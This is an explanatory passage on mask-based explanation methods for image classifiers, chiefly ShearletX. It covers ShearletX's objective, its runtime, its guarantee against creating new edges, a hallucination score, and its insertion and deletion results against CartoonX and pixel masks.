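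On 100 ImageNet photographs, keeping CartoonX's top-ranked coefficients brought the classifier's output close to the original faster than keeping the top-ranked pixels from other methods. Keeping random wavelet coefficients was no better than keeping random pixels, so using wavelets doesn't guarantee an advantage. But a small share of well-chosen coefficients can describe most of a photograph, which is how wavelet image compression works. A stricter control would therefore keep the largest coefficients without using the classifier to choose them.

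Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, found that CartoonX leaves blurry areas that are hard to interpret. Their method, ShearletX, uses shearlets, which are longer and can tilt to follow an edge. If $T$ is the shearlet transform and $u$ is random noise, it solves

$$\max_m \; \mathbb{E}_u\Big[f\big(T^{-1}(m \odot Tx + (1-m) \odot u)\big)\Big] - \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i - \lambda_2 \big\lVert T^{-1}(m \odot Tx)\big\rVert_1 ,$$

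where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The last term adds up the absolute pixel values of the explanation, so it removes smooth areas that the prediction doesn't need. For a 256 by 256 image, the mask has 49 values for every pixel, or about 3.2 million. ShearletX took 54 seconds per image on a small network, compared with 12 seconds for the smooth pixel masks of extremal perturbations.

Masking shearlet coefficients provably can't create new edges in a continuous image. Where an image has no edge, its coefficients shrink very quickly as the shearlets get finer. Masking multiplies the coefficients by numbers between 0 and 1, which can't make them shrink more slowly, so no edge appears.

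Digital images only approximate continuous ones, so some artificial edges can still appear. To measure them, the paper defines a hallucination score:

$$\frac{\text{edge pixels in the explanation but not in the image}}{\text{edge pixels in the image}} .$$

On 500 ImageNet photographs, smooth pixel masks scored close to zero for artificial edges, and ShearletX scored moderately higher. A score of around 0.01 means that very few artificial edges are visible. Pixel masks without smoothness constraints scored far higher than either, and in one case the mask produced an artificial barn.

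A low hallucination score doesn't rule out misleading explanations, because an optimizer can assemble a new pattern from real edges. In a photograph of clothes hangers that a network had misclassified as a crab, ShearletX kept lines that resemble a crab. The network may have detected a crab-like pattern in the full photograph, or the optimizer may have created one by removing the other lines. The score can't distinguish these possibilities, since every line was already in the photograph. The black-image test wouldn't help either, because a black image has no coefficients to keep and ShearletX would pass automatically. Switching off the channels behind the original prediction, as Zhang and McMillan did, would be more informative.

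ShearletX also kept more of the class probability per unit of image information than smooth pixel masks. One version of this score measures information by absolute pixel values for every method, which favors ShearletX because its objective already penalizes them. A fairer comparison used ordinary insertion and deletion curves for 50 photographs, with pixels ranked by their brightness in the ShearletX picture. ShearletX had the best insertion curves on two of three networks, ahead of Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, and its deletion curves were competitive. This suggests that ShearletX improves more than the appearance of explanations, but the test was small and didn't include other optimized masks.
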